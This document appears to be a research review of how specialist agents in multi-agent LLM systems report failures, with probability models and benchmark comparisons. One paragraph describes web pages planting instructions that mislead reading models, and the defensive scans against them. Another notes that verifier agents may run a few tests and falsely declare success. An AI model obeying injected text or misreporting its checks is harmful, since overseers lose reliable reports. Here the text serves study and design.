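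Qi and colleagues illustrate the argument with the task of summarising eight web pages. A model in charge of the loop might open the first page twice, skip the fifth and stop too early, while a three-line program would visit each page once. In their design, a failed specialist is a failed function call. If a specialist that reviews one file of code stalls or returns a badly formed result, the program can retry it, give the file to a stronger model, or record the file as unreviewed.

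For the heat-deaths task, such a program could look like this:

```
missing = []
for year in range(2015, 2026):
    report = search_agent(year)
    if report.status == "failed" and report.cause != "access refused":
        report = search_agent(year)
    if report.status == "failed":
        missing.append(year)
```

The program starts one search for each year from 2015 to 2025. If a search fails, the program retries it once, unless the site refused access. If there is still no result, it adds the year to a list, which it can later insert into the writing agent's task message. Because the program keeps count, the search agents don't have to notice that three of the eleven years are missing. The rule about refused access would also have helped Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrator with the blocked World Bank page.

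But somebody had to foresee the need for that rule, and the case for leaving recovery to a model is that many errors need a response nobody has planned. The model that asked for the note "drafts" could read the error text and choose "welcome" instead, without any code for that situation. After a refusal, the best response may be to try another source, ask the user or accept the gap, depending on what the report is for. A fixed program can choose among these only if its developer has listed them and found a rule for choosing. Qi and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and grant that open-ended research may go better with a model in charge.

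Their main measurement comes from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. Their system, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard listed 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. This is good evidence that their design works for such tasks, but weak evidence about failure reports, because the design also changes what the model sees at each step and the comparison didn't test who should decide on retries.

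Another advantage of code is that a program that reads only a status field can't follow instructions contained in a report. A web page can include instructions meant to mislead any model that reads them, and a specialist may copy them into its report. The protection is incomplete because the specialist that filled in the status field has read the same page. Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has scanned reports for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions certain permission settings. The scan can add a warning and make imitations recognisable as ordinary text, but it doesn't remove anything.

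The two approaches can be combined. Code is well suited to handling temporary faults and limiting the number of attempts. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends automatic retries with growing pauses between them, to avoid overloading a service that is already struggling. For loops in which one agent checks another's work, Anthropic recommends a maximum number of rounds and a fallback, such as asking a person or returning the best attempt with caveats. A model can then choose among the remaining options. Qi and colleagues' design also allows this, since their program can prompt a model to choose the next stage and branch on the answer.

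Neither approach helps if the status is wrong. If the search for 2018 returned the number of deaths in only the region's largest city and marked the task as completed, the program above would accept that number, and so would a model given only the status.

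## What theory says about failure reports

When a specialist reports a failure, the orchestrator may be able to have the work redone. If that doesn't succeed, it can tell the user what is missing, so a report can improve the final output even if nobody can repair the failure. Basic probability shows how large these effects are, and decision theory shows what a report should contain and when the orchestrator should check it.

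### The value of a flag

Suppose a specialist gets its part of a task right with probability p. It flags a share d of its errors. The orchestrator has the flagged work redone, which succeeds with probability r, and discloses a gap if the second attempt fails. Each part of the final output then has one of three outcomes:

- correct, with probability p + (1 − p)dr
- a hidden error, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d)
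- a disclosed gap, with probability (1 − p)d(1 − r)

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the results are:

| Share of errors flagged (d) | Correct | Hidden error | Disclosed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 |

The specialist is equally accurate in every row. If a task has five independent parts and all must be right, the chance of success rises from about 0.33 (0.8⁵) when the specialists flag none of their errors to 0.68 (0.926⁵) when they flag 90% of them. The chance that the output contains no hidden error rises more, from 0.33 to 0.90.

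If redoing the work never succeeds (r = 0), flags don't increase the share of correct parts, but they still turn most hidden errors into disclosed gaps. In the heat-deaths example, the user would learn that the trend leaves out the three years with severe heatwaves.

The calculation assumes that errors in different parts are independent, that specialists flag only real errors, that the orchestrator acts on every flag, and that a failed second attempt is always noticed. Only measurements can show how honest real reports are, but we can work out what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

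### False alarms

Suppose the specialist also flags 10% of its correct results, and the orchestrator replaces them with a second attempt that again succeeds 70% of the time. With d = 0.9, the share of correct parts falls from 0.926 to 0.902, and disclosed gaps rise from 0.054 to 0.078. Hidden errors stay at 0.02. The share of parts redone rises from 18% to 26%. The share of correct parts would fall below the original 0.80 only if the specialist flagged more than 52.5% of its correct results.

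Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose a hidden error counts as a loss of 10, a disclosed gap as 2 and a second attempt as 1, and a second attempt has a 30% chance of ending in a gap. Flagging a part then leads to an average loss of 1.6 (1 + 0.3 × 2), while leaving it unflagged leads to a loss of 10 if it is wrong. The specialist should therefore flag any result with more than a 16% chance of being wrong, even if the result is probably right.

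An orchestrator can also keep requesting new attempts until a check accepts one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the error rate of this policy and the average number of attempts it needs. By their formula, if 20% of attempts are wrong and the check misjudges 10% of both right and wrong results, 2.7% of accepted results are wrong and the orchestrator needs 1.35 attempts on average. If the check never rejected right results, the figures would be 2.4% and 1.22 attempts, so these false alarms mainly cause extra work in this example.

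The formula assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success regardless of how many earlier attempts failed. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic and found that error rates varied sharply between steps. A failed attempt is therefore a sign that the step may be hard, and a second attempt at it is less likely to succeed than the average attempt.

### When errors have a common cause

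Errors in different parts cluster if they have a common cause. Suppose that half the time a single random draw makes all five parts right or all five wrong, and otherwise the parts are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.56 without flags and 0.80 with them. Both figures are higher than if the parts were always independent, but the gain from flags is smaller, and an output that contains errors tends to contain more of them.

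A specialist reports fewer of its errors if the cause of an error also keeps it from noticing the error. A search agent that misunderstands "heat deaths" will probably apply the same misunderstanding when it reviews its work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying a checker's detection rate by the probability that the checker does not share the cause of the error. If the checker shares the cause half the time, a detection rate of 0.9 falls to 0.45. In the flag calculation, the share of parts with hidden errors then rises from 0.02 to 0.11, and the share of correct parts falls from 0.926 to 0.863. The effect is the same if the specialist flags 90% of its errors but the orchestrator overlooks half the flags.

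Common causes also limit the benefit of giving the same part to several specialists. Suppose three specialists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If they flag every error, the orchestrator needs only one unflagged answer, which it gets with probability 0.992. If the errors are silent, the orchestrator has to take a vote, and the majority is right with probability 0.896. If instead the three answers are independent only half the time, and otherwise are all right with probability 0.8 or all wrong, these probabilities fall to 0.896 with flagged errors and 0.848 with silent ones. Even with a very large number of specialists, neither method could then exceed 0.90.

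Flagged failures are also easier to handle mathematically. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of networks in which agents abstain, time out or lose messages, all of which leave a visible gap. Anchan and Sen point out that the theory does not cover wrong messages that are stated confidently.

There is good evidence that language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlation between models that are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) warns that a large majority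 may then reflect a single mistake. In the heat-deaths example, three specialists worked from the same incomplete file, so the consistency of their results was no evidence that the trend was right.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when agents work one after another. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), errors in a chain of four agents survived the three handoffs at rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The product of these rates is 10.6%, but 16.2% of errors survived all three handoffs. This may be because later agents treat a faulty value as authoritative and build coherent work around it, as *Maat* (2026) describes, so errors at successive stages aren't independent.

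Finally, the orchestrator can also make mistakes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models extract hazard statements for chemicals and combined their answers by majority vote. They calculated that if the voting step failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. Likewise, an orchestrator that spoils 5% of its outputs while assembling them can't be right more than 95% of the time, however good the failure reports are.

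### A report as a partition

A report can distinguish many more situations than a flag, which has only two values. Mathematically, a reporting rule is a partition of what the specialist might know. It sorts the possible states into groups, and the specialist sends the same message for every state in a group, so the orchestrator can't tell those states apart.

This simplified version of the heat-deaths example uses invented probabilities and losses. The search agent has either found data for all the years, been refused access to some of them, or stopped early. The orchestrator can respond in three ways, and the table gives the loss from each response in each state.

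| Response | All years found (probability 0.7) | Access refused (0.2) | Stopped early (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the final output | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask the user for the missing reports | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Resume the search agent | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the search agent writes "Done" in every state, the orchestrator's best response is always to ask the user, at an average cost of 1.3. If the agent reports whether the data are complete, the orchestrator can write the output when they are and ask the user otherwise, which lowers the average cost to 0.6. If the agent also reports why the data are incomplete, the orchestrator can choose the right remedy each time, and the average cost falls to 0.3.

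Suppose an orchestrator makes the best possible use of everything it reads, and reading takes no time or other resources. A less detailed failure report can then be as useful as a more detailed one but never more useful, because the orchestrator can ignore any extra distinctions. This holds whatever the probability of each kind of failure and the harm from a wrong decision. But no reporting rule can convey a difference that the specialist hasn't noticed.

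An agent can state its confidence accurately and still leave out the information needed to answer the question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. Combining these reports doesn't help determine whether they match, but exchanging the connector types would settle the question. In a larger version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the product details gave 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where agents had independent sensor readings of the same machine.

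### The limits of delegation

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole networks of agents. In its model, all agents may see some shared information, such as the user's request, and each may also get private information, such as the result of a search. The agents send messages along a network without loops, and the last one chooses an action. The network's reliability depends on the average loss from that action.

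Their basic result is that no such network can outperform an ideal decision maker that sees all the same information directly. Everything the network does depends only on that information and perhaps on some random choices, so the ideal decision maker could imitate the network and would choose differently only if that were better. A search agent can still be useful because it brings in new information, but an ideal orchestrator would do at least as well with the search results themselves as with a report on them.

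If all agents start from the same information, the number of agents and their roles affect the result only by changing the message that reaches the last agent. Designing the network then means deciding what this message should preserve. Ao and colleagues also measure what is lost by comparing the probabilities an ideal reader would assign after seeing all the evidence with those it would assign after seeing only the message. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the loss is the average squared difference between the two.

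For example, suppose a specialist reports "figures found" for every result, but half of its results have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 45% chance. The orchestrator can only assign each result the average, 70%. The probabilities of being right and of being wrong are then each off by 0.25, so the loss is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125.

An agent that verifies work only by rereading the final message can't do better than an ideal reader of that message. To do better, it needs new information, such as the result of a program test or a look at the original source.

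Ao and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 multiple-choice questions with GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly, a chain of three agents 43.5%, and a chain of five 22.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. But the chains were unusually restrictive. The first of the three agents was told to analyse the question without answering it, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. A normal orchestrator still has the user's request, so these figures are weak evidence of typical losses. The comparison of message formats is more informative. On 50 of the questions, three-agent chains scored 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

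They also examine what a specialist should report if it can choose among only a few messages. Suppose an orchestrator needs one free appointment, and 100 specialists each check a different clinic. Each clinic has a 10% chance of having a single free appointment, which is equally likely to be at any of 100 times. Each specialist has only two possible messages, and the orchestrator can open a clinic's diary at a cost.

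If the specialists report whether 10 a.m. is free, the orchestrator has a 9.5% chance of finding an appointment without opening a diary. If they report only whether anything is free, it can almost never book immediately. But the formulas of Ao and colleagues imply that the orchestrator has to open about nine diaries on average with the first kind of report and only one with the second. The report that gives the best chance of finishing immediately is much worse for recovery. By the same logic, if a failure report can include only one fact, "some years are missing" may be more useful than a precise detail that rarely matters.

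### Why a shorter report can still be better

The results so far assume an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the same assumption when they argue that a summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the text it summarises. They add that the comparison can reverse if a model uses a long context poorly. Such a model may extract more of the relevant information from a good summary than from the full text.

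Chu and Shen observed this with a table of 1,024 entries. An agent that received the whole table in compressed form and had to look up one entry was right in 22 of 25 cases. When the agent holding the table received the query first and sent only the relevant entry, all 25 answers were right. Allowing more reasoning also raised the score for the full table to 25, so sending only the relevant entry mainly reduced how much reasoning the receiving agent needed.

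Anchan and Sen describe the trade-off as one between an attention tax and a handoff tax. The attention tax is the increase in errors as an agent's context grows, and the handoff tax is the increase when an agent has to work from a summary. A summary is the best length when one more token would prevent as much error as it causes.

In one of their illustrations, which uses plausible rather than measured numbers, each additional token in the context raises the risk of failure at a step by about 0.0005 percentage points. At this rate, 6,000 tokens of search logs would add about 3 percentage points to the risk at every later step, while a 20-token warning about three missing years would add 0.01. The argument for short reports therefore supports leaving out logs, but hardly applies to a failure warning.

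Anchan and Sen measured both taxes on a bookkeeping task and predicted that a chain of agents would outperform a single agent on tasks longer than about ten steps. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They used only one model and didn't test shorter tasks, where they expected the single agent to win.

### When to check a report

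An orchestrator can't check everything, so it needs a rule for deciding what to check. Suppose a specialist reports that its result is right with probability c, and a check would find and repair any error. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − c) times the loss from an error. The orchestrator should check the result when this expected loss is greater than the loss from running the check.

Suppose an unchecked wrong result causes a loss of 10 and a check causes a loss of 1. The orchestrator should then check any result with a confidence below 0.90. If the specialist states a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss without a check appears to be 0.5, so the orchestrator skips the check. If such results are in fact right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 3, and the orchestrator should have checked. The overstatement raises the average loss by 2, from 1 to 3.

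The rule is closely related to one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort items into categories and may decline to decide. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, such a program needs to know only whether its confidence is above the threshold. Likewise, if the specialist stated 0.85 instead of the true 0.70, it would be badly calibrated, but the orchestrator would still make the right decision. Experiments are needed to determine how well real agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy.

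Ao and colleagues prove a more general version for human review, in which the reviewer may also make mistakes. The system should refer a case to a person if the expected loss from its own best action is greater than the expected loss from review, including the cost and any delay. A long discussion or a disagreement between agents is not in itself a reason for review.

If a check repairs only 70% of errors, its benefit falls by 30%, and the threshold in the example drops from 0.90 to about 0.86. A check with a very low cost is worth running almost every time. If counting the rows in the heat-deaths file costs 0.01 and would lead to a repair, the orchestrator should do it unless it is more than 99.9% sure that all the years are there.

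A calibrated report can still leave out information the orchestrator could use. A specialist's results might be right 95% of the time in one half of cases and 45% in the other. If it states a confidence of 0.70 for all of them, it is calibrated, but the orchestrator checks every result at a cost of 1 each. If it states 0.95 and 0.45 separately, the orchestrator can skip the checks on the better half, and the average cost, including missed errors, falls to 0.75.

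## Experiments comparing specialists with a single agent

An ideal reader loses nothing by working alone with all the evidence, but a real model may do worse as its context fills up, so only experiments can show whether specialists improve the final output. Compared with a single agent, specialists under an orchestrator have scored as much as 90% higher on some tasks and half as high on others. Tasks that split into independent parts tend to gain most. But several of the largest gains come from tests in which the specialists also did more computation than the single agent.

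### More agents use more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which an orchestrator plans a research project, starts several search specialists in parallel and combines their findings. On an internal test, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 with specialists running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator found them by dividing the work among specialists, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

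Anthropic gives neither the number of questions nor the two scores, and it attributes the gain mainly to the number of tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) concludes that the research system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. This ratio describes typical use and may have been different in the test. The test also can't show how well the single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

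However, a single agent can't always use a larger token budget well. Epoch AI argues that using that many tokens in one context would have required long-context abilities that models lacked in 2025. If so, specialists help make the extra computation possible, but it remains unclear whether a developer can get the same benefit more cheaply.

### An orchestrator trained to delegate

Anthropic's early orchestrators delegated badly. Some started 50 specialists for a simple question. Others sent task messages as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one such case, a specialist investigated the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the orchestrator's prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than 10 specialists for complex research. Epoch AI predicted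 that training would replace such rules.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that learned to delegate through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards as the model attempts tasks. Training changes only the orchestrator, while the specialists are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, because the final answer can be correct even when a specialist did its part badly.

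Besides the reward for the final result, the orchestrator gets a small reward for starting specialists, because it otherwise tends to do everything itself. It gets another for subtasks that specialists finish, which discourages it from starting specialists with nothing useful to do. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training. Because the specialists are frozen, the reward for finished subtasks can't teach them to claim false successes, but it could teach the orchestrator to prefer subtasks that are easy to finish.

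| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, a single agent scored 74.9% when its harness managed the context, for instance by discarding old material. This much simpler change gained 14.3 points, compared with 17.8 for the specialists. The gain on the internal benchmark is hard to generalise from, because the Kimi Team designed those tasks to reward parallel work. On WideSearch, the system with specialists reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

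These comparisons limit time rather than total computation. The Kimi Team counts "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest specialist in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten specialists. If one specialist needs 30 steps and the other nine need 20 each, the system takes 211 steps but only 31 critical steps. The Kimi Team also doesn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one, so its benchmark results don't show how much of the gain came from learning to delegate.

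### Results with similar budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups of agents on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried to give both equal resources, with the same tools, the same task prompts and a matched budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. In their centralised design, an orchestrator delegates over several rounds and checks the results. In their independent design, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. Two further designs let agents exchange messages directly.

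The table gives the average share of tasks solved, and the relative change from the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Change with orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% |
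| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

The agents' logs suggest why the results differ so much. For a question about a company merger, one specialist could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations. A single agent had to study these one after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent could build a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The orchestrator split looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

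The centralised system seems to have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, although their budgets were supposed to match. By the study's efficiency measure, the single agent solved about three times as many tasks per token, while the average success rates were almost the same. Perhaps the matched budget left out messages between agents. The extra tokens may explain part of the gain in financial research, but they can't explain the losses on planning.

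With a budget of only 4,800 tokens, the experiments also hardly test the benefit of keeping bulky material out of the orchestrator's context, and each agent in a group has few tokens to work with. For the two software benchmarks, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single score could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software benchmarks, but its statistical support is weaker than the study suggests. The study's strictest tests supported the finding that tasks easier for a single agent are also easier for the other designs, but did not clearly support a shrinking benefit from extra agents. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that extra agents will help. On BrowseComp-Plus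 and Terminal-Bench, the single agent solved about a third of the tasks, and an orchestrator didn't noticeably improve on either result.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequence of agents on questions that require several facts. They matched the number of thinking tokens they requested from the model. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a benchmark called FRAMES:

| Requested thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequence of agents |
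|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

With a very small budget, the sequence did much better than the single agent, but it wrote 527 words of visible text per question, compared with 138. It could do part of its reasoning in that text, outside the budget. At 10,000 tokens it still wrote about twice as much as the single agent, but its score was slightly lower. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budget because they found the provider's reported token counts unreliable, so even this comparison doesn't guarantee equal computation.

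*PACE* (2026) reviews several other comparisons with matched budgets. In one of them, taking the most common of several answers from the same model did at least as well as a debate between agents in 93% of settings. These results are weaker evidence about specialists such as a search agent or a code agent, because debaters usually all answer the same question, while specialists can each bring in different information.

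The gain in financial research remains when budgets are roughly matched, though it may be smaller. The 90.2% gain in Anthropic's test and the gains in Kimi K2.5 haven't been checked this way.

### Does an orchestrator catch errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while agents under an orchestrator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The factor is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, so it doesn't mean that the final outputs contained 17 times as many errors. It is hard to interpret for independent agents, because the study also reports a coordination failure rate of zero for them.

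The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. On the first four benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' results table, the single agent failed on an average of 53.4% of tasks, the independent agents on 63.0% (1.18 times as often) and the agents under an orchestrator on 53.7% (1.01 times as often). The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 also did not predict success once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency. This test was weak because the study gave each design a single factor for all six benchmarks.

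The rate of "context omission", in which an agent fails to use earlier information that it needs for the current step, is more relevant to reporting. It was 8.3% with an orchestrator, 24.1% with independent agents and between 15.8% and 25.2% for the single-agent baseline. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the orchestrator combining the results. That is plausible, but the group with an orchestrator also had more chances to notice an omission, because it took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for the independent agents and 7.2 for the single agent.

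The specialists' quality may matter more than the orchestrator's. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong specialists under a weak orchestrator did better than weak specialists under a strong one, for all three companies' models. An orchestrator that rejects a poor report still can't supply evidence that no specialist found.

### Removing specialists one at a time

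Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, tested a system much like the one in the heat-deaths example. One specialist clarifies the user's question, one finds a public dataset, one writes and runs programs to analyse it, and one writes the report. They gave the system 50 questions, such as "How prevalent is adult high blood pressure in the United States?", and repeated the test with five models. Then they removed one specialist at a time and left its work to the orchestrator. Another language model, which was not told which system had produced which report, compared the reports from the full and reduced systems.

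The table shows how often the full system won, counting ties as half a win. Each range gives the lowest and highest figures across models.

| Removed specialist | Wins on factual consistency | Wins on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the question | 61–98% | 74–100% |
| Finding data | 64–94% | 82–100% |
| Analysing data | 42–96% | 80–100% |
| Writing the report (four models) | 44–96% | 63–100% |

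The full system usually won, even with the strongest model. With GPT-4o mini, however, it won only 42% of comparisons on factual consistency against the version without the analysis specialist, which means the reduced version did better. Montazeri and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, interpreting the result as a sign that the model depends on that specialist for factual accuracy.

They also report 243 to 280 complete failures after removing the specialist for finding or analysing data. These figures come from an analysis of the judge's explanations, which may mention the same failure more than once. They can't be counts of failed reports, because five models and 50 questions give at most 250 reports for each removal.

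The scoring is also a problem. The judge decided which report better covered "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions", which closely match the jobs of the four specialists. For factual consistency, it checked for contradictions and whether claims matched the analysis in the report. The flawed report on heat deaths could do well on both criteria, since a rise of 2.8 deaths a year follows from the eight rows in the file.

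Montazeri and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal computation, and removing a specialist may remove more than a division of labour. Only the analysis specialist uses the system's environment for running code. If the orchestrator didn't take over that tool, the test partly measured the value of running code. The results support assigning responsibility for each stage, but they don't show that a single agent with the same tools and instructions would do worse.

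### The case for fewer specialists

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig argues from his experience with OpenHands, a framework for software development agents. His example is CodeR, a system in which separate agents reproduce a bug, find the faulty files, edit them and verify the result. The verifier can only answer yes or no, and it can't search for other affected files before deciding, because only the agent that finds faults has the tools for that. If that agent passes on only a summary of its search, the editor and the verifier lose details they may need.

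Neubig instead proposes one agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and a single prompt that combines the specialists' instructions. He accepts that a long prompt costs more and can distract a model. He also thinks separate agents make sense when one has access to confidential information or when they act for different people. He gives no measurements, but his argument is stronger now in one respect, because models can take longer prompts. When he wrote, Claude's context held 200,000 tokens, about a fifth of what is now usual.

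In 2026, Anthropic similarly recommended starting with a single agent, despite its earlier success with research. It reported that some teams had spent months building elaborate systems before finding that better prompts for one agent worked equally well. This is the company's account of other teams' experience, and it includes no scores. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

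When developers do divide the work, Anthropic advises them to divide it by the information each part needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because the reasons for its decisions are already in its context. Separate agents can research the Asian and European markets, however. By this standard, the heat-deaths task was badly divided. Searching, cleaning, analysis and writing are successive stages of the same work, and the writing agent needed information about what had happened during the search. A single agent would probably have had the website's refusals in its context when it started writing, though it could have omitted them from the draft.

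Anthropic makes an exception for specialists that verify finished work, because they can test the work without knowing how another agent produced it. But it warns that these specialists may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It therefore recommends explicitly telling them to run the complete test suite before reporting a pass.

Another common reason to use specialists is a large number of tools, but a single agent can instead look up tools as it needs them. Anthropic's Tool Search allows this, so the harness doesn't have to load every tool description at the start. Anthropic says this can reduce token use by up to 85% and helps the model choose the right tool, but it gives no accuracy figures.

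Independent evidence about the number of tools is weak. The benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' study had between 2 and 16 tools, and their analysis suggests that coordination does more harm when there are many. But the number of tools changed only when the benchmark changed, so other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. The raw scores also don't follow it closely. The orchestrator scored 1.2% lower than the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and 19.2% lower on Terminal-Bench, which has two. A direct test would be to give the same agent the same tasks with shorter and longer tool lists.

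### Why the effect of reports remains unclear

Replacing a single agent with specialists changes many things at once. Each specialist gets a different prompt, a smaller context and often fewer tools. The system usually spends more tokens, and the orchestrator receives reports instead of the original evidence. In Anthropic's research test, the specialists also ran a different model (Sonnet 4) from the single agent (Opus 4). Any of these changes could raise the score, and a large benefit from one could hide the damage done by poor reports.

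Kim and colleagues kept the tools the same, which removes one source of confusion but also means they didn't test specialists with limited capabilities. In PublicAgent, the specialist that finds data passes on a structured description with the number of rows, sample entries and the publisher's notes. Such a description would have shown that the heat-deaths file had only eight rows. But the experiment removed the whole specialist, never just the description, so it can't show how much the description helped.

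Anthropic's advice on large outputs has the same problem. The company suggests that specialists save their work in files and send the orchestrator only a reference, so that code or data doesn't lose detail as agents restate it. It says this improves fidelity and saves tokens, but gives no comparison. In the heat-deaths example, a file preserved the eight figures but not the reason for the missing three.

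To isolate the effect of a report, an experimenter could run the search agent once, keep its work unchanged, and run the same orchestrator from that point several times. The orchestrator would receive "Done" as the report in some runs and a structured partial report in others. Ao and colleagues ran a similar experiment comparing probabilities with prose as messages between agents, but their agents answered multiple-choice questions without tools.

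The usual scores also measure the benefit of honest reports poorly. Kim and colleagues measured the share of tasks that each system solved, so an orchestrator that discloses that three years of data are missing would get the same zero as one that presents a false trend as fact. Better failure reports could therefore make a system much safer to rely on without raising its score.

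## Experiments that inject faults between agents

Fault injection can show how a faulty report affects the final output, because the experimenter runs the same task with and without the fault and changes nothing else. If the run without the fault succeeds and the run with it fails, and the difference persists over many repetitions, the fault is very probably the cause. Repetition matters because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers tested computer hardware this way decades before language models existed.

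In experiments with agents, ordinary software usually detects a missing message, but an incomplete or wrong message often goes undetected. Recovery has depended less on the model than on whether the system could still get the correct information.

### Disturbing a message on its way

In the largest of these experiments, Zhou and colleagues placed a program between the agents that takes each message after the sender has written it and before the receiver reads it. In undisturbed runs, the program passes every message on unchanged. The 100 tasks involve an online shop, an administration site, a discussion forum, repairs to real software, and office work in a simulated company. Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in three layouts:

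| Layout | Path of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Sequential | From a worker to a verifier, then to an agent that makes the final decision |
| Flat | The same path, plus a direct copy from the worker to the decision agent |
| Hierarchical | From a worker back to the supervisor that delegated the task |

The hierarchical layout is closest to an orchestrator with specialists, although it has only one worker.

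The faults occurred at three points: the request that tells the worker what to do, the observation that a tool or website returns, and the handoff of the worker's evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In the heat-deaths example, these would be the task message to the search agent, the agency's table, and the search agent's report. Zhou and colleagues left the first message of each run alone because the work might never start without it.

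The main experiment had seven conditions. One had no fault, one had a lost request, and five had a fault at the handoff: missing content, altered content, an old message in place of the new one, a late message or a lost message. With three layouts, three models and three repetitions of each task, this made 18,900 runs. Further experiments brought the total to over 29,000.

Of the runs with an injected fault, 80.2% failed. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so the results for tasks that succeeded without a fault are more informative. About 97% of these tasks failed with a fault in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and between 37% and 62% failed in the flat layout, depending on the model.

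### Which failures were silent

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the system had continued after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping. The rate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Missing content at the handoff | 76.2% |
| Altered content at the handoff | 26.3% |
| Old message at the handoff | 10.0% |
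| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Late handoff | 0% |
| Lost handoff | 0% |

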